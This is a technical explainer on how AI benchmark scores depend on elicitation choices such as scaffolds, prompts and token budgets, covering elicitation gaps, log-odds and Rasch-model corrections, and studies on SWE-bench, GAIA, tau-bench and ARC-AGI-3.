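# How estimates of AI capability depend on assumptions about elicitation

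## What a benchmark score measures when elicitation is incomplete

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and a model's score is usually the share of tasks it solves. The score depends on the model, but also on the instructions the testers wrote, the software they put around the model, and how much computation they let it use on each task. Companies treat the score as a fact about the model when they use it to choose between models, and governments and developers do the same when they judge whether a new model is capable enough to be dangerous.

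Evaluators rarely try more than a few set-ups. Anyone who wants to estimate how the model would do under a better one has to assume how the score would change, and different assumptions lead to different estimates of capability from the same test result. Evaluators have no standard way to make this adjustment.

### One bug, two scaffolds

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real bug reports from Python software projects. In each task, the model receives a report and the project's code and has to fix the bug, and automated tests check whether the fix works. "Model" here means the trained network itself, whose parameters stay fixed during the test.

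A language model on its own only turns text into more text. To open a file or run a command, it needs a scaffold, which some sources call a harness. This is the program around the model that gives it text instructions (prompts) and tools, manages memory and turns outputs into actions. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, similarly defines an AI agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that equips it with tools.

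Suppose one model attempts the same bug under two scaffolds. The simple scaffold provides a single prompt and a command line. The model reads the bug report, edits the file that looks responsible and submits, but the tests fail because the bug has a second cause in another file. The staged scaffold has separate prompts for locating the bug and for writing a test that reproduces it, and it makes the model try again whenever that test fails. Under this scaffold, the model's first repair fails that test, so the model looks further, finds the second cause and passes.

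Real scaffolds differ in much the same way. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) notes that strong public scaffolds for SWE-bench Verified include features such as prompts for isolating the bug, test-writing and retries. It reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with a simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one.

The staged scaffold also used more computation, because every retry requires some. The inference budget is the computation a model may use while attempting a task, and evaluators usually count it in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Two scaffolds often differ in budget as well as design, unless evaluators hold the budget fixed.

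Elicitation is the work of getting a trained model to show what it can do, through prompts, scaffolds, computing budget or fine-tuning (a further round of training). The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* also lists generating several answers and keeping the best, and having copies of a model criticise one another. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together nine countries and the European Union. Its guide *Best Practice* (2026) says that elicitation need not aim at the upper bound of a model's capabilities, only at a level relevant to what the evaluator is measuring.

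The elicitation gap is then the difference between the observed score and the score reachable under a stated, stronger level of elicitation. The stronger level must be stated because the gap has no defined size without it. A model has one gap relative to the staged scaffold at a million tokens and another relative to the same scaffold at ten million.

### The cells nobody measured

Partial elicitation means testing a model under only some of the arrangements that could raise its score. The table below gives an example with invented scores for four models. A dash marks a combination that nobody ran.

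| Model | Simple scaffold, 1M tokens | Simple scaffold, 10M tokens | Staged scaffold, 1M tokens | Staged scaffold, 10M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | – | 50% | – |
| B | 85% | – | – | – |
| C | – | – | – | 60% |
| D | – | 40% | – | – |

Eleven of the sixteen cells are empty, and real collections of results are often emptier. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, gathered results for 216 models and 90 scaffolds across 17 benchmarks. Their dataset contains 497 of the 19,440 possible model-scaffold pairs, or about 2.6%. Individual leaderboards fill a larger share of their possible pairs because they list fewer scaffolds, but they can still have few models that ran under more than one. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, tabulated the coverage of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public ranking of AI agents.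 For its competitive-programming benchmark, they count 13 models, two scaffolds and 14 model-scaffold pairs, so only one model ran under both scaffolds. Coverage before HAL was no better. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found that earlier work had run four or more of HAL's listed models under the same scaffold on only two of HAL's benchmarks.

Expense is a large part of why elicitation is incomplete. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median cost of roughly $800 to run one agent through its selection of HAL benchmarks, and a state-of-the-art model can cost as much as $2,829 on a single benchmark. Testing every combination of model and scaffold is also difficult in practice. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) planned 6,255 runs to test five models under three scaffolds at two difficulty levels of GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks. He completed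 5,907 of them, but half of the 30 combinations were left incomplete, mostly because of a software fault on the provider's side. Completed runs can also produce wrong scores. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) traces a published 13-point gap between two scaffolds to errors in the evaluation pipeline.

A correction model estimates an unmeasured score from an observed score and an assumption about how elicitation changes results. The assumption can be as crude as "add ten points", or it can come from a statistical fit to many models and scaffolds. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses such a fit to predict results for a model and a scaffold that have been observed separately but not together.

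### Four things the number could mean

Judging whether a correction is accurate requires knowing its target quantity, the exact thing it is meant to estimate. People who quote benchmark scores have at least four different target quantities in mind.

The simplest thing a benchmark score can measure is the performance of a fixed system, meaning a specific model, scaffold and budget. A company that plans to deploy the system as tested wants to know exactly that, so it can use the score without correcting for elicitation.

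A researcher comparing two models, rather than two finished systems, wants to know how each model performs on average across scaffolds. Scaffolds help some models more than others, and this difference is called the model-scaffold interaction. Hardy and colleagues point out that the interaction is part of what the buyer of a finished system pays for, but is error for someone ranking the models themselves. They measured the consequence on HAL's nine benchmarks with a reliability coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of variation in measured standings that reflects real differences in the thing being ranked. Depending on the benchmark, the coefficient was between 0.935 and 0.994 for fixed systems, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for the underlying models on the same data. The average also depends on which scaffolds are included. Hardy and colleagues use contemporary scaffolds resembling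 those on the leaderboard, so their model rankings may not hold for other kinds.

Safety assessments usually need a third quantity, the score that a specified actor could reach with specified effort. The AI Security Institute notes that malicious actors vary in elicitation skill, subject expertise and access to computing resources, so a lone amateur and a well-funded team would get different scores from the same model. METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous autonomous capabilities, has proposed a way to estimate this score without doing all the work the actor might do. Its guidelines (METR, 2024) aim to estimate what is reachable with "moderate amounts of elicitation effort". The evaluator does some basic elicitation and then sorts the remaining failures. If the scaffold cut off the task instructions by mistake, the failure is spurious, and the evaluator may fix the problem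 and rerun the task or count the run as a success. If the model reasoned wrongly about a difficult technical concept and no obvious fix exists, the evaluator counts the failure as real.

Counting a failed run as a success is a simple correction for incomplete elicitation. METR's overview of its resources warns that this correction can overestimate capability if evaluators treat real limitations as spurious, and underestimate it if an easily fixable limitation never shows up as a distinct failure. The guidelines describe their recommendations as informed guesses.

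The last quantity is the highest score that any elicitation could produce. This is what people often seem to mean by a model's "true" capability, and it is the most problematic of the four. Each properly measured score sets a lower bound on this maximum, but no finite number of tests can rule out a cleverer scaffold that scores higher. METR similarly says that it is hard to put an upper bound on what clever prompting and tooling might achieve. Taken literally, the maximum is also trivial, because a scaffold with the solutions written into its prompt would score 100%. A useful definition has to exclude some kinds of help, which is close to specifying an actor and an effort.

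The right correction to a benchmark score depends on the target being estimated, as Model A in the table shows. It scores 30% under the simple scaffold. If the target is the system as tested, the correction is zero. If the target is the equally weighted average over these two scaffolds at one million tokens, the correction is ten points, to 40%. For an actor who has the staged scaffold and a million tokens per task, it is twenty points. For the maximum over all elicitation, the table shows only that the correction is at least twenty points. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that treating a score as evidence of capability already presupposes a theory of what capability is.

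### Log-odds and the basic item response model

Suppose the target is Model B's score under the staged scaffold at one million tokens. We can't estimate it by adding Model A's 20-point gain to Model B's 85%, because that would give an impossible 105%.

Statisticians avoid this by shifting probabilities on the log-odds scale. The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). For 30%, the ratio is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, and its logarithm is −0.85. For 50%, the ratio is 1 and the log-odds is 0, so Model A's gain from 30% to 50% is 0.85. Model B starts at 85%, which is 1.73 in log-odds, and the same gain takes it to 2.58. A log-odds value x converts back to a probability through the formula 1/(1+e^(−x)), which gives 93% for Model B. The formula always gives a probability between 0 and 1, but the estimate may still be wrong because it assumes that Model B would gain as much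 as Model A, which is an assumption in log-odds or any other unit.

Log-odds are also the natural unit of item response theory, which psychologists developed to score examinations and which AI researchers have taken over for benchmarks. Its most basic form, the Rasch model, gives each test-taker an ability θ and each task a difficulty β, and sets

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β))).

The log-odds of success equal ability minus difficulty. A test-taker whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and one whose ability is 0.85 lower succeeds 30% of the time. Adding the same constant to every ability and every difficulty leaves these probabilities unchanged, so analysts fix the zero point by convention.

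In *CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of defensive security tasks, each agent attempted each of 250 tasks four times. A model fitted to the results predicts that three tiers of agent would solve the task of median difficulty 77%, 61% and 42% of the time (log-odds of 1.21, 0.45 and −0.32). It also predicts that even the strongest agent would solve each of the 66 hardest tasks less than half the time.

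Elicitation complicates the use of such a model in two ways. First, the "test-taker" in agent benchmarks is normally an AI model together with its scaffold, and Krsteski and Meyer note that the fitted ability may partly reflect how effective the scaffold is. An ability estimated under one scaffold is therefore not enough to predict how the AI model would do under another. Second, a correction in log-odds has to specify whether it applies to each task or to the total score, because the results can differ. For example, a test-taker of ability 0 has an expected score of 50% on two tasks with difficulties −2 and +2. Raising the ability by 0.85 raises the expected score to 59%, whereas applying the same shift directly to the overall 50% gives 70%.

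### Two kinds of error

Every benchmark score carries sampling error, because the testers could have chosen different tasks and because a model may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to treat scores as estimates with standard errors. How much of the error counts depends on what the score is meant to estimate. NIST's *New Report* separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. The second needs wider intervals because the choice of questions adds uncertainty.

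Adding tasks reduces sampling error at a known rate. If a model scores 40% on 100 independent tasks, the standard error is the square root of 0.4 × 0.6 / 100, or 4.9 percentage points, and the 95% interval extends about ten points on either side of the score. With 10,000 tasks, it extends about one point.

Testing on more tasks does not reduce the error from a wrong elicitation assumption. Model D scored 40% under the simple scaffold with ten million tokens. If an evaluator assumes that the staged scaffold would add 20 points when it would really add five, the corrected estimate is 60%, give or take ten points on 100 tasks or one point on 10,000. The true figure is 45% in both cases, so the extra tasks only narrow the interval around the wrong number.

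Hardy and colleagues found a related limit in real data. They studied model rankings rather than corrected scores, but the limit has the same cause. Adding tasks averages out the differences between tasks, but testers must add scaffolds to reduce the effect of the model-scaffold interaction. With HAL's existing scaffolds, even an infinite supply of similar tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most about 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-navigation benchmark, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. To reduce the error in an elicitation assumption, evaluators have to run some of the missing model-scaffold combinations and measure how much the scores change.

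## How far scores move with the scaffold and the prompt

Several groups have run the same model under more than one scaffold, and any correction model has to be consistent with their results. In an early experiment from March 2024, METR assembled 195 tasks, from simple programming and server repair to question answering, and gave each agent up to 500,000 tokens per task. Under a basic scaffold, the raw version of OpenAI's GPT-4, trained only to continue text, succeeded on 5% of the tasks. The June 2023 release scored 30% under nearly the same scaffold. The difference was OpenAI's post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant.

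METR then tried to raise the score itself by rewriting the prompts and adding tools for editing files and browsing. In the final version, the scaffold generated eight possible actions at each step and carried out the one that a separately trained model rated highest. These changes raised GPT-4's score from 30% to 38%. Both scores have 95% intervals of about six points on either side, and the gain was not statistically significant. In log-odds, METR's changes raised the score by 0.36, compared with 2.1 for post-training.

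METR tentatively concluded that it is not easy to make a competently post-trained model dramatically more capable. It picked tasks of a difficulty that suited its agents, which tends to exaggerate the differences between them. The experiment could also have understated the possible gains, because METR left obvious techniques untried and could fine-tune only through OpenAI's restricted interface. Two public scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of the simple ReAct design, did noticeably worse than METR's own basic scaffold with the same model.

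### Three scaffolds and five models on GAIA

METR put most of its effort into improving one model's scaffold, so its experiment says little about whether the same change helps different models equally. Starace designed his GAIA study to test this, and registered his predictions before collecting data. He used three scaffolds:

- ReAct is a single loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting.
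- Planner-actor-rater gives the model three roles in turn. It plans, acts on the plan, and then judges the answer and sends it back if it needs more work.
- Planner-then-executor has the model write a plan without any tools and then follow it.

Each of the five models had three attempts at 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2). The table gives the Level 2 scores. The main figures count a run as a failure if a software fault ended it, and the figures in brackets leave those runs out.

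| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 43% (51%) | 22% (24%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 62% (74%) | 60% (71%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 70% (84%) | 66% (82%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% |

Opus had the largest gap in the study, scoring 28 points higher under planner-actor-rater than under ReAct. That figure leaves out 43 of Opus's 258 Level 2 runs under planner-actor-rater, which ended because of the fault. The fault ended no runs under ReAct, which had a different browsing tool. Leaving out the 43 runs assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the rest. The gap is 14 points if they count as failures, and would have been 31 points if all of them had succeeded. Counting them as failures is appropriate for a buyer who wants to know what the system delivered that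 week, but not for someone estimating what Opus can do under a working scaffold.

Starace predicted that the three flagship models, Opus, Gemini and GPT-5.5, would be less sensitive to the scaffold than the cheaper ones. Among the Anthropic models, this held at Level 1 when he excluded faulted runs. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. At Level 2, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. Counting faulted runs as failures changes the Level 2 gaps to 20, 10 and 14, so Opus is no longer the most sensitive, but the gap still doesn't shrink steadily as models get stronger. A statistical test rejected equal scaffold effects across models whether faulted runs were excluded or counted as failures.

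Starace offers two explanations, but his data do not distinguish between them. A poor scaffold may waste more of a strong model's ability when the task is hard. Or Opus may have had little room to improve at Level 1, where it already scored 83% under ReAct.

The gap between the best and worst scaffolds can never be negative, so random variation alone produces a positive gap. GPT-5.5's gap at Level 2 is six points, with an interval that excludes zero, but the interval for every direct comparison between two of its scaffolds includes zero.

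Starace switched off the models' extended reasoning mode to control costs, so the gaps may be different with it on. The scaffolds also had different tools (a web browser for ReAct, web search and a text editor for the other two), so any comparison with ReAct mixes the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools.

Planner-actor-rater and planner-then-executor had identical tools, which makes them the cleaner comparison. With faulted runs excluded, Opus scored only 1.3 points higher under planner-actor-rater, so the design of the loop may explain little of its 28-point gap. But Haiku scored 26 points higher under planner-actor-rater and Gemini scored 11 points lower, and tools cannot explain why the two models moved in opposite directions.

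### Leaderboard submissions and a small test on tau-bench

Public leaderboards cover far more scaffolds than one researcher can afford to run, but nobody controls who submits what. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) analysed 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified, of which only 61 named a single identifiable model. Among models that appeared with at least two scaffolds, the median gap between a model's best and worst scores was 15.6 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which appeared with nine scaffolds, had a gap of 29.8 points.

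Some of that range would exist even if the scaffold stayed the same. Five pairings of scaffold and model were submitted more than once, with a median range of 5.4 points between submissions. This suggests that scaffolds matter beyond ordinary variation, but the comparison is rough. Ranges tend to widen with more entries, and submissions of one of the five pairings differed by 23 points, probably because its developers kept changing the scaffold. Teams also differ in how much work they put in and which model they tune for. Liu and colleagues therefore describe their results as associations rather than causal effects.

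They also tested whether the scaffold's effect on scores depended on the model, and found that it did in six of nine comparisons after correcting for the number of tests. A scaffold called epam-ai-run led SWE-agent by 19 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by 10 with Claude 4 Sonnet. The order of epam-ai-run and another scaffold, Agentless, reversed when GPT-4o replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even so, an additive formula with one fixed effect per scaffold and one per model closely fits a connected subset of the scores.

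*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on tau-bench, where an agent helps a simulated user while following set policies. The study ran three models under the benchmark's four built-in scaffolds. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by up to 0.267, and GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one scaffold but came last under another. However, each combination of model and scaffold was tested on only 15 tasks, so 0.267 is a difference of four tasks. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the random variation was about as large as the effect.

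ComtradeBench, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, shows how a scaffold can completely hide differences between models. The agent has to collect trade records from an unreliable data service, but the original scaffold handled the retries, removed the duplicates and submitted the result. On one task, seven models submitted identical data. When Zhang and colleagues left those decisions to the models and checked the submissions against the true records, the scores ranged from 0 to 1. No correction model could have recovered those differences from the original scores, because those scores did not depend on which model was used.

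### Memory settings on ARC-AGI-3

The largest recent difference comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. Its score compares a model's efficiency with that of human players. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports 62.7% for OpenAI's flagship model under the Standard scaffold and 99.9% under the Provider Adapter scaffold. Under the Standard scaffold, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

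OpenAI had found the likely cause two months earlier, using an older model. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long, so the model had to keep working out the game afresh. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and condensed the history, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI ran this test itself and benefits from a higher score, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support the same conclusion.

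The scaffold's effect on a single model's score also depends on other settings, such as reasoning effort. Astra's two headline scores come from different effort levels. When both scaffolds use maximum effort, the gap is 36 points. At low effort it is 80 points, with the Provider Adapter raising the score from 17.5% to 98.0%. Astra scores at least 96.7% with the Provider Adapter at every level, so effort hardly matters under that scaffold. An evaluator who added the scaffold effect measured at maximum effort to the 17.5% low-effort score would underestimate Astra's score with the Provider Adapter by more than 40 points.

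ARC Prize reports both scores because the Standard scaffold compares models under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures a model with the features its developer built for it. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison did this, setting Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% under the Standard scaffold. Astra's best score under the Standard scaffold was 62.7%.

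### Comparisons that found little difference

A change of scaffold does not necessarily affect scores. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested whether METR's own general-purpose scaffolds were holding models back compared with commercial coding products. It measured each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 was tested under ReAct and Anthropic's Claude Code. GPT-5 was tested under OpenAI's Codex and Triframe, a METR scaffold that generates and rates several actions at each step.

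METR resampled its results to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, or about half. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which suggests Codex did worse, but the difference is not statistically significant. Earlier checks on other models had also found no major improvement.

These results do not prove that the scaffolds are equivalent. METR says that its adaptations of the two products were still rough, and that people mostly use them interactively, while the tests had no user. To check whether Claude Code needed more tokens, METR gave it four times as many, and the estimate barely changed. Preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so even two scaffolds from the same organisation may suit different models.

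*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) reported a broader test in October 2026. Liu and Han argue that most published scaffold gaps come from single runs, and that nobody had checked whether changing the scaffold affects scores more than rerunning the same one. For example, the position paper *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites scores of 45.9% and 55.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 under two scaffolds on the harder SWE-bench Pro. Gaps of that size look less reliable given an earlier result that Liu and Han cite, in which scores varied by up to six points across ten runs of one unchanged set-up on SWE-bench Verified.

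Liu and Han ran seven models under Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal mini-SWE-agent, and repeated many of the runs. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of about 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. Four of the models also attempted a set of 445 tasks, where eight of the twelve comparisons between two scaffolds ruled out a true gap of more than five points.

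The exceptions were large and went in both directions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored eight to nine points lower than the other two scaffolds on the larger set. Liu and Han link this gap to responses that hit a length limit and that OpenCode did not continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks over two runs. That result comes from only 45 tasks, and Liu and Han calculate that a test of this size would detect a difference of a dozen points only about half the time.

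*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan et al., 2026) found somewhat larger gaps on 274 office and software tasks. It tested ten models under seven scaffolds and gave partial credit for partly finished work. For nine of the models, the average score differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points between the best and worst scaffold. For Qwen3.8-27B the gap was 39.2 points, partly because the model had trouble with some scaffolds' tools. Each combination ran only once, so some of the smaller gaps may be random variation.

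Their results also support part of the prediction that failed in Starace's study. Models with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds (a rank correlation of −0.76, or −0.67 without Qwen). But this did not hold for full completion, where the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model with the highest average score, still varied by nine points. Whether stronger models are less sensitive therefore depends partly on how the benchmark awards credit.

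Yao and colleagues also tested whether matching scaffolds to models improves results. They chose the best scaffold for each model on one set of tasks, then compared these choices on other tasks with a single scaffold shared by all models. Average scores changed by no more than 0.14 points, while the rate of full completion rose by about 2.6 points. So a real difference between models can be of little use for predicting average scores on new tasks.

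These smaller gaps are compatible with the large ones on ARC-AGI-3 and GAIA, because most of the recent coding comparisons involve scaffolds that already work reasonably well. Where researchers have traced a large gap to a cause, the weaker scaffold often hindered the model by deleting its reasoning, leaving its answer incomplete or giving it tools it could not use properly. Adding features to a working scaffold seems to matter less. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, likewise concludes that a scaffold's complexity does not predict its effectiveness.

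### Prompt wording and rigid scoring

Researchers have also reported large effects from changing only the wording or format of a prompt. Part of the effect comes from how evaluators mark answers. Suppose the correct option is B and a model replies "the second one". A scorer that looks for the letter B marks the reply wrong. If a different prompt leads the model to write "B", its score rises, although it chose the correct option both times.

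*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from how answers were scored. Earlier studies typically searched the output for a fixed pattern or compared the probabilities the model assigned to each possible answer. When language models instead judged whether an answer's meaning was correct, the results showed that the older methods had often exaggerated the effect of the prompt. The judging models agreed closely with human annotators.

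Scoring is unlikely to explain all prompt sensitivity. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) describes a benchmark by Cao and colleagues in which even strong models did substantially worse on the least favourable of several equivalent prompts. This is a harsh standard, because the worst of many results will look bad even if most prompts work equally well, but it matters to anyone who needs the model to work reliably. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) measured sensitivity using more than matched answers. It tested 50 open models on prompts that differed only in details such as letter case and separators, and concluded that several factors influence how sensitive a model is.

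The same problem can affect agent benchmarks. When METR compared scaffolds, it found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained stray spaces or line breaks, and it rescored those runs. Evaluators should rule out such errors before they attribute a gap to elicitation, and they can often do so by checking saved outputs, without rerunning the model.

### What a correction model may assume

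The evidence doesn't support adding a fixed bonus to a model's score for a better scaffold, whether in percentage points or log-odds. In Starace's Level 2 results, with faulted runs excluded, Opus gained 1.40 in log-odds when it moved from ReAct to planner-actor-rater. Adding the same gain to GPT-5.5's ReAct score of 76% gives a prediction of 93%, but GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Predictions made this way for the other three models are also too high, by 7 to 15 points.

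A correction model can't rely on a fixed ranking of scaffolds either, even for a single AI model. Liu and Han found that Qwen3.8-27B did about eight points worse under OpenCode than under Claude Code on SWE-bench Verified. On a second benchmark, Yao and colleagues found that the same model did three points better under OpenCode, which was its best scaffold. The second difference is small and comes from single runs, and the two teams' settings may have differed. But an evaluator who used the first result to correct the score on the second benchmark would have adjusted it in the wrong direction.

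When a recent model moves between two well-tested coding scaffolds, it is reasonable to start by assuming that its score will change by a few points in either direction. The correction should also allow some probability of a much larger change, because a few combinations of model and scaffold fail badly. If the original scaffold discarded the model's reasoning or cut off its answers, a correction of a few points is probably far too small, and the evaluator would do better to fix the fault and rerun the test. There is not yet good reason to assume that the correction shrinks as models become more capable.

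## Correcting a score for the scaffold

An evaluator who can't rerun a model under a better scaffold has to estimate the gain from a reference model that ran under both scaffolds. The results on GAIA and SWE-bench suggest that gains often don't carry over from one model to another. Even if the gain does carry over, the evaluator has to decide what "the same gain" means for a model with a different starting score, and there are at least four reasonable definitions.

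### Four versions of the same gain

Let r₀ and r₁ be the reference model's scores under the weaker and the stronger scaffold, and let p be the other model's score under the weaker one, all written as proportions. The corrected score q can come from any of these formulas:

- Add a fixed number of points: q = p + (r₁ − r₀).
- Multiply by a fixed ratio: q = p × r₁/r₀.
- Close a fixed share of the distance to 100%: q = p + g(1 − p), where g = (r₁ − r₀)/(1 − r₀).
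- Shift the log-odds by a fixed amount: log(q/(1 − q)) = log(p/(1 − p)) + d, where d is the reference model's gain in log-odds.

The reference model is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with the simple scaffold in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* and 62.2% with the best public scaffold. That is a gain of 29.2 percentage points, a ratio of 1.885, 43.6% of the distance from 33% to 100%, or an increase of 1.21 in log-odds. The table applies each of these four measures of the gain to three hypothetical models.

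| Observed score | Fixed points | Fixed ratio | Fixed share of the distance | Fixed log-odds shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39.2% | 18.8% | 49.2% | 27.1% |
| 30% | 59.2% | 56.5% | 60.5% | 58.9% |
| 70% | 99.2% | 131.9% | 83.1% | 88.6% |

At 10%, the highest estimate is more than two and a half times the lowest. At 30%, all four estimates are within about four points of each other. At 70%, the ratio gives 132%, which is impossible.

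The formulas agree at an observed score of 33%, because the evaluator fitted each one to the reference model, which has that score, and they diverge on either side. Near 33%, a one-point drop in the observed score lowers the corrected score by 1.9 points under the fixed ratio, about one point under fixed points or the log-odds shift, and 0.6 points under the fixed share. A model at 30% is only three points from the reference, so the choice of formula hardly matters. A model at 10% is 23 points away, and the estimates end up 30 points apart.

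One reference model isn't enough to tell which formula is right, because each formula has one number that can be set to fit the model's two scores exactly. A second reference model would help if it started from a very different score. The choice of formula can also change which of two models ranks higher. If another model scored 35% under the best scaffold, the model observed at 10% would rank above it under fixed points or the fixed share, but below it under the fixed ratio or the log-odds shift.

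### How the scaffold would have to work

Each formula is correct if the weaker scaffold lowers scores in a particular way. The fixed ratio would be right if that scaffold crashed at random and so lost 47% of every model's successes. A model that could solve every task would then score only 53%, so an observed score of 70% shows that the assumption is false. An evaluator who caps the corrected score at 100% hides this contradiction.

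The fixed share would be right if the stronger scaffold rescued 43.6% of any model's failures. Weak models have the most failures to rescue, so they gain the most. A model that scores 10% gains 39 points, compared with 13 for one that scores 70%. This formula applies the fixed-ratio method to failures instead of successes, multiplying the failure rate by 0.564. That change raises the estimate for the 10% model from 18.8% to 49.2%.

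Adding a fixed 29.2 points to every model's score is right only if the stronger scaffold lets every model solve the same additional 29.2% of tasks, perhaps by supplying a missing tool. That is hard to believe of a model that can barely do the other tasks, and impossible for any model that already scores above 70.8%.

The log-odds shift multiplies the odds of success by 3.3. It keeps every estimate between 0 and 100%, which makes it the safest default of the four, but it has no obvious mechanism. It also assumes that a score of 100% is possible. Liu and colleagues found that the ten highest entries on SWE-bench Verified all fail the same 51 of its 500 tasks. If no scaffold could solve those 51, the shift should apply only to the other 449, and the estimate for the 10% model rises from 27.1% to 29.4%. If 30% of tasks were unsolvable, it would rise to 41.9%.

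None of the four is an established correction for benchmark scores. Medical statisticians make a similar choice when they apply a drug's effect to patients with a different baseline risk. They can express the effect as a difference in risk, a ratio of risks or a ratio of odds. In work on AI agents, researchers have fitted versions of the fixed-points and log-odds formulas to many models and scaffolds at once. This makes better use of the data than relying on a single reference model, but it still relies on the assumption that a scaffold helps every model equally.

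### Splitting an agent's ability in two

Ge and colleagues apply the log-odds shift to individual tasks. They start from the Rasch model and divide the agent's ability between the AI model and its scaffold:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θₘ + θₛ − β))).

Here θₘ is the ability of the AI model, θₛ is the ability of the scaffold and β is the difficulty of the task. Switching from a scaffold with an ability of −0.5 to one with an ability of 0.5 adds 1 to the log-odds of success on every task, whichever model is used. An agent that solved a task 50% of the time would then solve it 73% of the time, and an agent that solved it 12% of the time would solve it 27% of the time.

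The split lets Ge and colleagues combine leaderboards, which often share a model or a scaffold but rarely the same pairing of the two. They used published task-by-task results from SWE-bench Verified, the harder SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 (work in a computer terminal) and GSO (making software run faster).

The fitting procedure looks for abilities and difficulties that make the recorded successes and failures likely. It also uses hierarchical priors, which pull each estimate towards the centre of its group, and it estimates the strength of that pull from the data. Computing the result exactly would be slow, so Ge and colleagues use a standard approximation called variational inference.

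Their most relevant test was whether their statistical model could predict results for pairings of AI model and scaffold it had not seen. In each of five rounds, they held out some agents and fitted the statistical model to the rest. They then made predictions for every held-out agent whose AI model and scaffold both appeared in the remaining data, in other pairings. An evaluator faces the same problem when a table of results has no entry for a pairing.

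The predictions were scored by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen successful run received a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failed run. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

| Benchmark | Baseline | Additive model | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.852 | 0.930 | 0.949 |
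| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.839 | 0.923 | 0.935 |

The baseline predicts each task's average success rate among the other agents. The oracle is an ordinary Rasch model fitted to all the results, including held-out ones, so it approximates the best this kind of model could do. On SWE-bench Verified, the additive model closes about four-fifths of the gap between the baseline and the oracle.

### Why a high AUC doesn't validate a correction

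AUC measures only whether predictions are in the right order. Suppose an agent attempts four tasks and solves the two easier ones, scoring 50%. One set of predictions gives it chances of 90%, 70%, 40% and 20%, for an expected score of 55%. Lowering the log-odds of each prediction by 2 gives 55%, 24%, 8% and 3%, for an expected score of 23%. Both sets rank the two solved tasks above the two failed ones, so both have a perfect AUC of 1, but only the first is useful as an estimate of the score.

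A scaffold correction in the additive model is this kind of shift. It moves all of one agent's predictions up or down together, so it can't change their order. The correction affects AUC only through comparisons between agents. Even in those comparisons, much of the ordering comes from the tasks. The baseline makes the same predictions for every agent and still reaches an AUC of 0.852.

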